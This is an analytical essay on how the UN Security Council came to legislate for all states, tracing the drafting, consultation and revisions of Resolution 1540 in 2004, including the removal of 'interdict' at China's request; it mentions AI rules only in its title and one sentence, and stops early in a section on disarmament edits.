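# Winning consent for Security Council lawmaking: the methods behind Resolution 1540 and their use for binding AI rules

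## Security Council lawmaking and the objections to it

The United Nations Security Council has primary responsibility for international peace and security. It has 15 members, but its decisions bind all 193 UN member states, including the 178 that have no vote. For most of its history the Council used this power on particular crises, such as an invasion, a civil war, or a government's refusal to hand over bombing suspects. Since 2001 it has also, a few times, written general rules for every state, much as a parliament does for citizens. The best-known case is Resolution 1540 of 28 April 2004, which obliges states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-State actors. Many governments shared the aim but disliked the method, so the sponsors consulted widely, changed the text and offered help. A Council resolution that bound every state to rules on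 artificial intelligence would probably face the same objection.

### How fifteen states bind 193

The Council's power comes from the UN Charter, the 1945 treaty that every member has accepted. In Article 24, the members give the Council its responsibility for peace and agree that it acts on their behalf (quoted in Hou, 2023, *Legitimatizing UN Security Council as Legislator*). In Article 25, they agree to "accept and carry out" its decisions. Chapter VII adds stronger powers, which Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004) explain in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*. Under Article 39, the Council first determines that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. It may then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as economic sanctions, or military action under Article 42. Article 103 puts members' duties under the Charter above those in any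 other treaty. Lawyers dispute whether a court may review a Council decision. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst conclude that states have to treat every resolution as valid until the International Court of Justice takes such a case.

Under Article 27, a substantive decision needs nine votes in favour and no veto, which is a vote against by a permanent member (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States). By long practice, a permanent member's abstention does not block a decision. The ten elected members serve two-year terms and have no veto. Africa holds three of their seats, the Asia-Pacific states, Latin America and the Caribbean, and the Western group hold two each, and Eastern Europe holds one.

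Africa, Asia-Pacific and Latin America together hold seven elected seats, so in principle they can block a resolution by all withholding their votes. The draft could then get at most 15 − 7 = 8 votes, one short of the nine it needs. If even one of the seven votes in favour, the draft can reach nine. The permanent members, if they agree, need only 9 − 5 = 4 elected members. Three of those can come from the Western and Eastern European seats, which leaves one vote to find in the other regions. Each permanent member that abstains increases the number of elected votes needed by one. The seven seats also do not always all go to developing countries. When Japan or South Korea holds an Asia-Pacific seat, the others have six, which is too few to block a resolution because 15 − 6 = 9.

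In April 2004, Algeria, Angola, Benin, Brazil, Chile, Pakistan and the Philippines held seven of the seats on the Security Council. Several had serious doubts about Resolution 1540, but all seven voted for it. Algeria's ambassador told a newspaper afterwards that, for a state without a veto, "it is very difficult to remain outside the consensus" (Johnstone 2008, *Legislation and Adjudication in the UN Security Council*).

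Permanent members who agree among themselves can usually find the votes, but a vote does not secure buy-in, meaning acceptance that shows in what states say and do after adoption. General rules depend heavily on that acceptance. Talmon (2005), in *A Biztonsági Tanács mint világtörvényhozás*, the Hungarian text of a well-known article on the Council as world legislature, defends the power to make such rules but doubts that anyone can monitor whether some 190 governments pass and enforce complex criminal, financial and export laws. The European Commission, which checked comparable duties in 25 countries, had about 24,000 permanent staff, while the UN office that analysed states' reports on counter-terrorism had about twenty experts.

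### What makes a resolution legislative

A legislative resolution is a Council decision that sets general duties for all states, without tying them to a particular conflict or end date. Hou defines such a duty as binding, abstract and general. Talmon compares two orders to freeze assets that show how legislation differs from a sanction. Resolution 1390 of January 2002 told all states to freeze the funds of Osama bin Laden, al-Qaida, the Taliban and their associates. Resolution 1373 of September 2001 told all states to freeze the funds of anyone who commits, attempts or helps to commit terrorist acts. The wording is nearly the same, but Resolution 1390 is a sanction against known people and groups, while Resolution 1373 also covers people no government has heard of yet.

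Scholars count the cases of Security Council lawmaking differently. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst found two by 2004, Resolutions 1373 and 1540, and left out the war crimes tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda because the Council had created those for specific conflicts. Talmon counts four, adding Resolutions 1422 (2002) and 1487 (2003), which asked the International Criminal Court not to pursue cases for twelve months against personnel on UN operations if their home states had not joined the court.

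All this was new. As late as 1995, the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal had held that the UN system had "no legislature, in the technical sense of the term" (quoted in Tsagourias 2011, *Security Council Legislation, Article 2(7) of the UN Charter*).

### Resolution 1373: a law in seventeen days

The United States drafted Resolution 1373 after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the Council adopted it unanimously on 28 September with almost no consultation of UN members outside the Council. The resolution obliges every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorist funds and deny terrorists safe haven. It does not define terrorism, which spared the Council an argument that had stalled a General Assembly convention for decades. Several provisions came almost word for word from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing. Talmon notes that only four states had joined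 that treaty, so it was far from entering into force. The Council imposed much of the treaty's substance on every state in one evening. Szasz (2002) quickly recognised, in *The Security Council Starts Legislating*, that it was new for the Council to give orders to all states in a context "not limited to disciplining a particular country".

The mood that month explains the speed. Johnstone cites Nicholas Rostow, then legal adviser at the US mission to the UN, who thought agreement might have been impossible even a few weeks later. Some delegations, especially the French, also wanted to keep the United States working through the UN.

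The response to the resolution suggests that consultation alone does not decide how states receive a rule. In January 2002, 37 states and the Palestinian observer spoke in a Council debate about carrying out the resolution. By Talmon's reading of the record, none of them objected that the Council had legislated. Jeremy Greenstock, the British ambassador who chaired the committee in charge of the resolution, admitted he was surprised by how receptive the members were.

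Marschik (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislator?*, observes that Resolution 1540 provoked much more intense reactions than the Council's first legislative act, despite months of negotiation and a public debate. One legislative act could pass for an aberration, as Marschik puts it, but a second looked like the start of a practice. The quarrel over the 2003 invasion of Iraq had also, in Johnstone's account, deepened scepticism about the Council's purpose. With only two cases, which differed in many other ways, nobody can say how much consultation affected the reaction.

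### What Resolution 1540 requires

The first three operative paragraphs of Resolution 1540, which Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst summarise, set out the duties. Paragraph 1 forbids states to support non-State actors that try to make, acquire, possess, transport or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. Paragraph 2 obliges states to pass and enforce laws that prohibit these activities and any help or finance for them, particularly where the purpose is terrorism. Paragraph 3 requires domestic controls over the weapons, their means of delivery and related materials. States must account for these items, protect them physically, police their borders, and control exports and trans-shipment, with penalties for offenders. These controls apply to a state's own facilities and ordinary industry as well as to terrorists, so they cover a chemical company that ships controlled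 goods without a licence.

### Five objections

Governments and lawyers objected to this way of making law on several grounds. Speakers tend to combine these objections, but a sponsor can address some of them and do very little about others.

The most basic objection is that the Council has no authority to legislate. Egypt made this objection in the 2004 debate, and Indonesia, Iran and Algeria thought global legislation incompatible with the Charter. India worried about "new and wider powers of legislation on behalf of the international community". Their reading of the Charter is reasonable. It gives the General Assembly the task of encouraging the development of international law, and under Article 26 the Council only draws up plans for regulating armaments and submits them to the members. Gerald Fitzmaurice, a judge of the International Court of Justice, had written in a 1971 dissent that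 the UN's founders set up the Council "to keep the peace, not to change the world order". Several legal scholars, including Matthew Happold, hold that the Council may act only on specific situations. The sponsors of Resolution 1540 disagreed about whether it was legislation. Germany's ambassador, who presided over the Council in April 2004, spoke openly of a step towards legislating for the rest of the membership, while the United Kingdom denied that the resolution was legislation.

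Talmon answers that the meaning of "threat to the peace" has broadened through practice. The Council's members had declared the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat in January 1992, twelve years before Resolution 1540, and the General Assembly has also described general phenomena in such terms. The measures listed in Article 41 are only examples of what the Council may do. Talmon adds that if the Council may freeze the funds of everyone behind one attack, it may freeze the funds of everyone who commits such attacks. This inference is weaker than the argument from practice, because a judge's power to sentence any particular thief does not include the power to write the law of theft. Hou goes further and accepts a legislative role because nothing in the Charter rules it out, which is an argument from silence.

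Even defenders of Council lawmaking disagree about its limits. Talmon reads Article 26 as preventing the Council from forbidding all states to develop or possess a type of weapon, though he reports that Szasz thought it could. Wang (2025), in *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council*, rejects a legislative power altogether but still concludes that the resolutions bind. If a critic of the power accepts that states must comply, the dispute over authority matters less in court than in ministries and parliaments, where officials can cite it as a reason to delay complying. A sponsor cannot remove the objection through drafting, but can narrow it, for instance by tying the rules closely to a recognised threat.

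Critics also call the Council unrepresentative. Nepal complained in 2004 that "opaque and exclusive" decision-making inspired little confidence among the states excluded from it. Talmon replies that the same complaint would apply to a decision to authorise war, which surely needs at least as much democratic backing as a rule on bank accounts. That is a fair point, but an authorisation of force concerns one conflict, while a legislative resolution binds every state with no end date. The grievance is also old. Binder and Heupel (2015) analysed states' statements about the Council in General Assembly debates from 1991 to 2009 and concluded that it suffers from a legitimacy deficit. Only reforming the membership would remove that deficit, though consultation can reduce resentment of it in a given case.

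Another objection concerns consent. A state can normally refuse a treaty, or object persistently while a custom forms, and Marschik points out that Chapter VII lawmaking overrides this freedom along with the legal equality of states. The American scholar José Alvarez, whom Tsagourias quotes, objected that the Council thereby "circumvents the vehicle par excellence of community interest", the multilateral treaty. India, which has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, told the Council in writing that it would accept no obligations from treaties it had not signed or ratified. Talmon thinks states already gave their consent in Article 25. Hisashi Owada, a judge of the International Court of Justice whose view Hou reports, was more cautious. In his view, Article 25 is in theory a collective agreement to obey, but in substance it contains no specific consent to any particular matter.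 Most African and many Asian members joined the UN after independence and had no part in writing Article 25. A sponsor can partly meet the consent objection with a savings clause, which states that the resolution does not affect existing treaty rights and duties.

Another objection is that the rules favour powerful states. Alvarez and Detlev Vagts, another American jurist, wrote of "hegemonic international law", in which a dominant state uses common institutions to turn its own preferences into everyone's obligations. Resolution 1422 fits this description fairly well, since the United States was among the states outside the International Criminal Court whose personnel it shielded. When the Council renewed the arrangement in 2003, only twelve of its fifteen members voted in favour. Suspicion of Resolution 1540 centred on nuclear weapons. The five permanent members are also the five states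 that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, and the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, recorded fears during the negotiations that the text would legitimise possession by some states while neglecting the duty to disarm. Pakistan objected to control lists drawn up by export-control groups to which it did not belong. Unlike the objections about authority and consent, these concern a resolution's content, which its sponsors can change.

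The last objection is about the burden of compliance. Paragraph 3 of Resolution 1540 applies to a small island state with no nuclear or chemical industry as well as to an exporter of reactors, although the word "appropriate" in the text leaves states some discretion. In 2016 the 1540 Committee, the Council body that receives states' reports on the resolution, counted 64,076 possible measures, a figure that Wang cites, or 332 for each of 193 states. A government with a small legal staff and other emergencies is more likely to be indifferent than defiant, and money and training help it more than reassurance does.

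### What would make such lawmaking legitimate

Each objection can weaken a rule's legitimacy. States that think the wrong body made the rule, or made it in the wrong way, may withhold consent, cooperation or compliance. Johnstone traces this problem mainly to a "deliberative deficit". The idea comes from theories of deliberative democracy, which hold that a decision gains authority when those who make it justify it publicly with reasons that the people subject to it could accept. Johnstone wants those outside the Council to be given reasons and to be able to answer them, but does not ask for equal votes for all states, and doubts that these would make an international body more democratic. A state that regards the process as legitimate has a motive to comply even with a rule it would not have chosen. Almost every state must pass legislation to carry out Resolutions 1373 and 1540, so Johnstone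 argues that better deliberation should make such decisions more effective.

The evidence for this argument is thinner than the theory. For Resolution 1540, Johnstone drew on the debate records and on interviews with diplomats from Brazil, India, Pakistan, Spain and the United States in July 2004, less than three months after the vote. These sources can show what delegations resented, but not whether a better debate would have produced more export control laws. Johnstone also warned in 2008 that the regimes under Resolutions 1373 and 1540, and an older one for sanctions on individual terrorists, were at risk of collapse. All three survive, so either the warning was too pessimistic or the repairs the Council had begun to make helped.

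Asada (2007), in *WMD Terrorism and Security Council Resolution 1540*, welcomes the resolution because it works like a treaty that every UN member has ratified instantly. Treaties against terrorism have developed as a patchwork, with no guarantee that a new one will arrive in time for a new danger. But Asada argues that effectiveness against an urgent threat does not excuse everything, and that if more such lawmaking is inevitable, states need some shared understandings about when and how the Council may do it. These would hold from one resolution to the next, whereas Johnstone wants better discussion of each resolution. Asada favors such conditions because legitimacy keeps a rule effective over the long run and because the rule of law among states has value in itself.

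Others have proposed similar conditions. Switzerland told the Council in 2004 that a legislative role was acceptable only in response to an urgent need. Talmon derives such a test from the Charter. He argues that Council legislation is always emergency legislation, so treaty-making and custom must be inadequate, and the duties must have a genuine link to peace and security. Egypt wanted any such rules to lapse once states had negotiated a treaty, but Talmon rejects that condition and the Council left it out of Resolution 1540. Eric Rosand, an American lawyer who defends Council legislation, also wants safeguards each time the Council legislates, because states are more willing to cooperate when they think it has stayed within its competence.

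Talmon's most practical condition is that any state that asks to speak has a right to do so before the Council votes on legislation. Article 31 of the Charter lets a state that is not on the Council take part in a discussion, without a vote, when the Council considers that state's interests "specially affected". Talmon argues that legislation meets this test for every UN member because it touches the vital interests of them all. On a narrower reading, a rule that affects all states equally affects none of them specially, and the Council could exclude all non-members from its most far-reaching decisions. The Council recognised no right to speak in 2004, but its open debate of 22 April gave more than thirty non-members the chance to comment on the draft of Resolution 1540.

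## Consulting non-members before the vote on Resolution 1540

When non-members spoke on 22 April 2004, the permanent members had been working on the text for about six months. The elected members had officially had it for four weeks, and the vote was six days away. Governments other than the permanent five still won changes, nearly all of them to the preamble, the deadlines and the safeguards. The core duties hardly changed.

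### Drafting among the five

On 23 September 2003, President George W. Bush asked the Security Council for a resolution that would make every state criminalise the spread of weapons of mass destruction, adopt strict export controls and secure sensitive materials. He offered American help in drafting the laws. Two days later the British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, told the General Assembly that the Council had ignored the subject for ten years. *Security Council Resolution 1540* (Datan 2005), a detailed history of the negotiations, reports that Britain had already sent its European Union partners an unofficial discussion document, or non-paper, earlier that year. It drew on the experience of the Council's counter-terrorism committee. The partners discussed creating a similar committee for proliferation and generally liked the idea.

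A first draft circulated among the permanent members in October. At times there were separate American, Russian and consolidated texts, with a new version every three or four days. Between 16 and 19 December, the drafters put two operative paragraphs (those that set out what the Council decides or asks for) under Chapter VII. By January, Chapter VII covered all the operative paragraphs. China was the last of the five to agree, and did so only after the word "interdict" was removed.

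The talks were formally closed, but Datan calls them "intentionally porous". Elected members, other governments, journalists and campaigners saw early drafts and commented on them. Datan says these were not ordinary leaks, because the negotiators knew that such a sensitive subject needed outside comment, but gives no source for that motive. A government could comment only if someone passed it a copy, and it could not make the drafters answer.

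### Five weeks for everyone else

The United States presented the agreed draft to the full Council on 24 March 2004. Its ambassador, John Negroponte, told reporters that the five permanent members had needed "a certain amount of time" and that he now wanted to move as fast as possible. The Acronym Institute's *US introduces Draft Resolution on Non-Proliferation into the UN Security Council* (2004) reproduces his remarks and the draft. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, reported that experts from all 15 Council members began work on the draft the next day.

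The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom and the Lawyers' Committee on Nuclear Policy obtained early drafts of the resolution. Through Abolition 2000, a network of groups opposed to nuclear weapons, they urged supporters to write to the Council and their own foreign ministries to demand a public session. Datan also lists draft language for all 15 Council members, a legal memorandum, a letter of appeal and statements to the press on 31 March.

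The Council held a public session, but it is hard to say how much the campaigners influenced that decision. Canada, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland formally asked for one. China and Spain, both on the Council, later said they had favoured it all along. New Zealand's ambassador justified the request by saying that the resolution would fail without member states' acceptance and that the Council had to dispel any impression of "negotiations behind closed doors".

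Gunter Pleuger, the German ambassador presiding over the Council, told a press conference on 2 April that a "positive groundswell" was forming behind a Council resolution. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, which carried the remark, added that many UN members were worried about the Council legislating without a debate in the General Assembly. The sponsors met the Non-Aligned Movement on 6 April and also briefed regional groups. In these meetings, unlike in a public debate, delegates could ask what a phrase meant and hear an answer.

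Brazil, an elected member, tried to change the whole approach by circulating a non-paper to the Council on 8 April that avoided the term "non-proliferation" and spoke of denying non-State actors access to the weapons. Brazil's ambassador, Ronaldo Sardenberg, argued that this would have avoided many legal and political difficulties. In the nuclear treaties, non-proliferation is part of a bargain that also includes disarmament, so the word invites every state without nuclear weapons to ask about disarmament. Spain, one of the sponsors, answered that states can also supply terrorists, so a term that covered only non-State actors would be too narrow.

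According to Sardenberg, the sponsors were willing to look at the non-paper but were "not really responsive to it". They issued a revised draft on 15 April. Brazil then limited itself to a small number of amendments, which it circulated on 20 April. Two days later, it complained that the text included only a few proposals.

### The debate of 22 April

Accounts disagree on how many states spoke. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a page by a disarmament group, puts the figure at over a third of the UN's members but names only 48 states, omitting Egypt, Ireland and Nicaragua. The morning record of the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004) lists 30 speakers, 15 from the Council and 15 from outside it. The afternoon record adds 21 more from outside the Council. The total of 51 speakers was 27 per cent of the 191 states then in the UN, while a third would have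 been 64. Of the 51, 36 were from outside the Council. Some states spoke for many others, such as Ireland for the European Union and Malaysia for the Non-Aligned Movement.

Pleuger asked each speaker to keep to four minutes. The two sessions lasted five hours, so speakers took nearly six minutes on average. All 36 non-members that asked to speak did so.

Nobody opposed the aim of keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. Pakistan came closest to questioning the need for the resolution, saying that the threat was real but not imminent and that terrorists were much less likely to get nuclear weapons than the other two kinds. Singapore replied in effect that a small, crowded country could not wait to find out how imminent the threat was, because a single attack might destroy it. The most common complaint about substance was that the draft neglected disarmament. Many speakers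 also found its terms vague.

South Africa raised the most concrete concerns. Its ambassador, Dumisani Kumalo, pointed out that materials with both peaceful and military uses are found in hospitals, universities, veterinary clinics and agricultural research centres. South African law regulated such goods through defined lists, but the draft resolution had no list, so countries might control different goods. Kumalo also doubted that export controls would catch terrorist groups, the most likely offenders. He argued that such a group would buy through a front company, and officials could refuse the sale only if another government had shared intelligence about the real customer.

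Procedure divided the speakers much more. The 36 non-members fall roughly into three groups:

| Position on the Council making these rules | Non-members |
|---|---|
| Objected to the Council legislating, or wanted states to negotiate the rules elsewhere (10) | Cuba, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Iran, Mexico, Namibia, Nepal, Nigeria, South Africa |
| Accepted it with reservations, for example as an exception, a stopgap or a first step (10) | Japan, Jordan, Kuwait, Liechtenstein, Malaysia (for the Non-Aligned Movement), New Zealand, Peru, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland |
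| Raised no objection of their own (16) | Albania, Argentina, Australia, Austria, Belarus, Canada, Ireland (for the European Union), Israel, Kazakhstan, Lebanon, Nicaragua, Norway, Sweden, Syria, Tajikistan, Thailand |

Another reader might put two or three of these states in a different group. Peru, for instance, wanted nothing done at the expense of a treaty negotiated on an equal footing, a position close to that of the objectors. All ten objectors are developing countries, but so are some states in the other two groups. Kuwait, for example, endorsed the Non-Aligned Movement's statement and then gave the draft its "moral and political support".

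The Philippines, an elected member, spoke first and argued for holding the debate. Its ambassador, Lauro Baja, said his country made no weapons of mass destruction and had nothing to proliferate, yet would carry the same obligations as countries that did. "Those who are bound should be heard," he said. His argument was partly practical, since UN members at large would have to turn the resolution into working law.

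Algeria supported the resolution but denied that the Charter gave the Council any mandate to legislate, so its ambassador, Abdallah Baali, treated the resolution as an exception. He proposed that states open treaty talks while carrying it out and finish them quickly, perhaps in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. He also wanted a fixed end date for the committee overseeing the resolution. Algeria's plan would have given every state a say eventually without delaying the response to the threat. Its obvious weakness was that the conference had been deadlocked for years.

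India had sponsored General Assembly resolutions on the same threat in the two previous years, and both passed by consensus. India would have preferred to build on existing agreements, though it accepted that this could take years. It said earlier counter-terrorism resolutions had produced repetitive reports and burdensome bureaucracy without matching results. It also asked who would "monitor the monitors" and wanted capable states from outside the Council to sit on the new committee.

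Iran and Cuba were the most suspicious of motives. Iran called the reference to disarmament cosmetic and said that a quick vote would please "the domestic constituencies of certain States". Cuba feared that the United States and its partners would cite the text when stopping other countries' ships. Indonesia said that the five permanent members had taken several months to examine the draft, and that everyone else needed adequate time too.

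In the afternoon session of the UN Security Council, Egypt said it was surprised that the sponsors wanted a vote before the end of the month. It argued that the Council's work is by nature temporary and immediate, so the Council is poorly suited to designing lasting arrangements. Mexico worried about the precedent the resolution would set for "other new issues on the world agenda", and Nepal warned the Council against acting as world legislature, administration and court at once.

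Malaysia's statement for the Non-Aligned Movement was milder than several members' own statements. Malaysia thanked the sponsors for consulting beyond the Council, called the meeting of 6 April very useful and did not dispute the draft's intent. It asked for more on disarmament, clearer definitions, a defined mandate for the committee and no use of Chapter VII. It hoped the resolution would become the basis for a negotiated treaty, and urged the Council not to rush. A joint statement from a group that large has to be acceptable to all its members, so sponsors who listened only to that statement would have underestimated the opposition.

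The order of speaking limited the exchange. All 15 Council members spoke before any non-member did, so the sponsors defended the draft before hearing most of the criticism, and none of them spoke again that day. That falls short of the deliberation Johnstone calls for. The American delegate, James Cunningham, had already spoken of the resolution the Council "will adopt in the coming days".

### What changed and what did not

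According to the record of the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004), all 15 members voted in favour on 28 April, and the text had seven sponsors: France, the Philippines, Romania, Russia, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. Pakistan said it was able to vote yes because the sponsors had revised the draft three times.

Most of the changes can be dated by comparing the drafts with Datan's history and with what speakers said on 22 April. These came before the debate:

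- By 24 March the permanent members replaced "interdict" with "take cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking".
- By 24 March they added a Council committee to receive states' reports.
- By 15 April the sponsors put a reference to disarmament obligations in the preamble.
- By 15 April they made clear that the resolution would not force any state into a treaty it had not joined.
- By 15 April they gave the peaceful settlement of disputes more prominence.

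These came after it:

- The committee's maximum life rose from six months to two years.
- The deadline for states' first reports moved from 90 days to six months.
- A second line in the preamble encouraged states to carry out the disarmament treaties they had joined.
- The sponsors deleted the phrase "illicit acquisition", which implied that some acquisition was lawful.
- States would now pass their laws "in accordance with their national procedures".
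- A new line in the preamble tied the Council's action to its responsibilities under the Charter.
- The operative part gained a mention of cooperation for peaceful purposes.
- The sponsors grouped the binding paragraphs together at Pakistan's request.

The sponsors refused these requests:

- Brazil, Algeria and Benin wanted Chapter VII to cover only the main duties.
- Germany and the Non-Aligned Movement wanted disarmament in the operative part.
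- Algeria, Egypt, Iran and Syria wanted a reference to zones free of weapons of mass destruction.
- Algeria wanted a call for an early treaty, and Nigeria wanted a clause allowing a treaty to replace the resolution.
- Brazil wanted "non-access" and similar terms in place of "non-proliferation".
- The Non-Aligned Movement wanted clearer definitions.
- South Africa and Peru wanted a list of controlled items.
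- India wanted places on the committee for states outside the Council.
- Sweden wanted guaranteed access to national courts for people who said the measures had violated their rights.
- Germany wanted explicit wording on verification and security assurances.
- The Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia and Iran wanted more time.

Some of the dates are inferred. Brazil was still asking on 22 April for respect for national legislatures and for a mention of the Council's Charter responsibilities, and Iran complained that the operative part omitted peaceful cooperation, so those three changes probably came later. The paragraphs seem to have been regrouped very late, because the press release for the day of the vote, the United Nations' *Security Council Decides All States Shall Act to Prevent Proliferation* (2004), has the final wording but the old paragraph order.

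Two edits could support either side of the debate. Pakistan welcomed the word "henceforth", which made clear that the resolution did not apply to earlier conduct, but the Philippines had already praised that feature on 22 April. The other edit made the text stricter. In March, paragraph 1 only called upon states to refrain from supporting non-State actors. In the final text, after five weeks of consultation, the Council "decides" that they shall refrain, which adds a binding duty.

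### Improvement or ratification

Pleuger, speaking for Germany after the vote, said that the text had improved since the sponsors brought it to the other members, and he welcomed the progress of the previous four weeks. The changes support his view, because reporting after six months instead of 90 days gives a ministry much more time to review its criminal code, customs rules and laboratory controls. A two-year committee also has time to answer questions and arrange help. The Philippines, which still wanted a clearer mandate for the committee on 22 April, was a sponsor by the day of the vote.

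A sceptic could reply that the permanent members had settled the essentials in March. Seven of the twelve operative paragraphs in the draft of 24 March are almost identical in the final text, including paragraph 3, on domestic controls, which demands the most work from governments. The paragraph on national laws gained only the phrase about national procedures. The wording of the definitions did not change, although many speakers had called them unclear.

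The debate also looks less decisive given what Council members were already saying. On 22 April, before any non-member had spoken, Britain, Chile and Germany supported a two-year committee and Spain called six months too short. France said in the same session that the reporting timetable would improve. According to Datan, the United States agreed to the committee about two weeks before the vote, and therefore before the debate.

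One way to isolate the effect of the debate is to look at requests that only non-members made that day. South Africa and Peru asked for a list of controlled items, Sweden for access to courts, and India for places on the committee. All of these requests failed. Israel, which supported the draft, offered four precise amendments, and none is in the final text. No edit can be traced to a request that came from non-members alone. The requests that succeeded had a backer on the Council, usually Brazil, Pakistan, Germany or one of the sponsors.

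This test probably understates what non-members achieved. They had commented privately on drafts for months, and the first disarmament reference and the protection for states outside the treaties were both added during that period. Elected members also raised other states' concerns in the negotiations. Pakistan, for example, endorsed the Non-Aligned statement and said it hoped the debate would make the sponsors more responsive. The approaching debate may also have encouraged the sponsors to revise the draft a week beforehand.

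On this evidence, the permanent members decided what states had to do by bargaining among themselves, and consultation changed how long states had and what protection they received. Non-members had most of their influence through private meetings and elected members. The public debate mainly put their objections and the sponsors' assurances on the record. A non-member that wanted to change the text needed the support of a Council member before 22 April.

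## Removing interdiction and adding disarmament

China could veto the resolution, so it could get the text changed without other states' backing. It objected to the word "interdict", which the United States removed before the elected members officially received a draft. States without nuclear weapons wanted the resolution to mention disarmament, and over the next five weeks the sponsors added a mention to the preamble, the opening part that gives the Council's reasons. These edits made the resolution easier to vote for without changing its binding duties.

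### From "interdict" to "cooperative action"

Datan quotes the paragraph on shipments that was in the December 2003 drafts. Its replacement appeared in the draft of 24 March 2004 and became paragraph 10 of the resolution word for word.

- The December paragraph asked states to "cooperate to prevent, and if necessary interdict, shipments" that would contribute to proliferation, as far as national and international law allowed.
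- The March paragraph, like the final one, asks them to "take cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking" in the weapons, their means of delivery and related materials, again within national and international law.

Both versions use "calls upon", the Council's usual phrase for a request, so neither obliged any state to stop a ship. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst write that early drafts would have authorised forcible interdiction where it was consistent with national and international law. Their description seems too strong for the December paragraph, since permitting what the law already allows gives states no new power.

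The fear of forcible interdiction made more sense from January, when Chapter VII also covered the paragraph containing the word "interdict". A government that wanted to board a foreign ship could then have claimed that the Council's enforcement powers authorized the boarding.

The new wording is also narrower. It covers only illicit trafficking, which must break some law, whereas the old wording covered any shipment that "would contribute to" proliferation, which could include a lawful sale between governments.

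### The Proliferation Security Initiative

The word "interdiction" worried China because the United States already led a coalition to intercept suspect cargo. President Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative in Krakow, Poland, on 31 May 2003, and eleven countries published a Statement of Interdiction Principles that September. The initiative is a political arrangement without a treaty. Its participants agree to tighten their laws, share information faster, stop people under their jurisdiction from carrying suspect cargo, and permit or carry out interceptions.

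In a February 2004 speech, which Datan reproduces, Bush said the partners were "prepared to search planes and ships". He cited the BBC China, a German-owned ship that had been heading for Libya with centrifuge parts, which can be used to enrich uranium. He also urged the Council to pass the resolution quickly. A government reading the speech could easily conclude that the resolution and the coalition were parts of one plan.

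A state can search ships in its own ports and ships that fly its own flag. On the high seas it generally needs the consent of the flag state, the country where the ship is registered, and Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst conclude that the initiative provides no legal basis for intercepting ships without it. The United States partly addressed this through treaties with Liberia and Panama, two of the largest ship registries, which let it stop and search their ships in certain circumstances. The initiative's participants also decide for themselves which states and groups are "of proliferation concern". A Council resolution that endorsed interdiction might have made those choices look like the UN's own.

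According to the Arms Control Association, China doubted that intercepting suspect ships was legal. Cuba later made the fullest public argument, telling the UN Security Council on 22 April that most states had had no chance to help design the initiative and that its participants might stop any cargo on arbitrary criteria. Cuba thought this could violate the right of innocent passage through territorial waters and the rules on jurisdiction over ships on the high seas. Datan considers such fears of broad interpretation rational. The United States and Britain had recently claimed that Resolution 1441 of 2002 gave them a sufficient basis for attacking Iraq, though other Council members had read it differently.

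### Who obtained the deletion

The drafts of January and February still contained "interdict". The Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 22 March, 2004* (2004) listed a news item on Chinese support for a UN ban on proliferation, so the five permanent members had probably settled the matter by then. Two days later, a reporter told the American ambassador, John Negroponte, that Chinese diplomats were describing the provision as "kicked out" of the text. The transcript published by the Acronym Institute shows that Negroponte replied "Well, look - any other questions?" when asked whether Washington had dropped the provision in exchange for China's acceptance.

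China was more open about its role. Its ambassador, Wang Guangya, told the UN Security Council on 22 April that the reference to interdiction had been deleted at his delegation's request. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst credit "China and others" without naming the others. Other governments had seen the drafts unofficially and may have encouraged China, but the deletion came a month before non-members of the Council had a formal hearing. China agreed to the draft only after the word was removed, so this is one of the clearest cases in the record of a concession to a veto holder.

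The United States gave up little by deleting the interdiction language. Negroponte said that nothing in the draft precluded the initiative, which operated under existing international law. Datan links the new wording to a British and French view that international law permits whatever it does not prohibit. On that view, the coalition did not need the Council's permission to search ships in its members' ports. The deletion mattered more on the high seas, where a clear Council endorsement might have helped the coalition argue against a flag state's objections.

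Removing the word "interdict" gave every other country with ships at sea the same protection as China. If a coalition member boarded a ship without consent and cited the resolution, the flag state could answer that the drafters had considered the word and taken it out. China's public statement makes that easier to prove. But Cuba, which knew about the removal when it spoke, still found the text "ambiguous enough" for some states to claim the Council's approval.

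### How supporters used paragraph 10

Cuba was partly right. In the afternoon session, recorded in the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting (Resumption 1)* (2004), Norway, a participant in the initiative, agreed that states needed "cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking" and immediately called the initiative a very useful response.

After the vote on 28 April, the United States went further. Its delegate, James Cunningham, told the UN Security Council that the resolution called for cooperative action to "stop, impede, intercept and otherwise prevent" trafficking. He said the initiative was valuable for this purpose and invited all states to join. Two speakers later, China called for peaceful means, dialogue and strict compliance with international law, but did not challenge his wording. Arms Control Today's *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution on Denying Terrorists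 WMD* concluded that China had removed the explicit reference to interdiction, but that the concept remained in a vaguer phrase.

Cunningham used paragraph 10 as political support and did not say that it gave anyone a new power to board ships. He added that cooperation should be consistent with "national and international legal authorities". Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst find that the paragraph echoes the Statement of Interdiction Principles but does not authorize forcible interdiction.

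British politicians seem to have read paragraph 10 the same way. In July 2004, three months after the vote, the House of Commons foreign affairs committee urged the government to seek a Council resolution that would resolve the initiative's legal difficulties. That request would have made little sense if paragraph 10 had already resolved them. States were also negotiating rules at the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, for boarding suspect ships. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst expected that boarding would normally still require the flag state's consent.

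### Edits for states without nuclear weapons

States without nuclear weapons objected instead that the March draft would have required them to do more against proliferation but did not mention disarmament. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they had agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for a promise of disarmament and access to peaceful nuclear technology.

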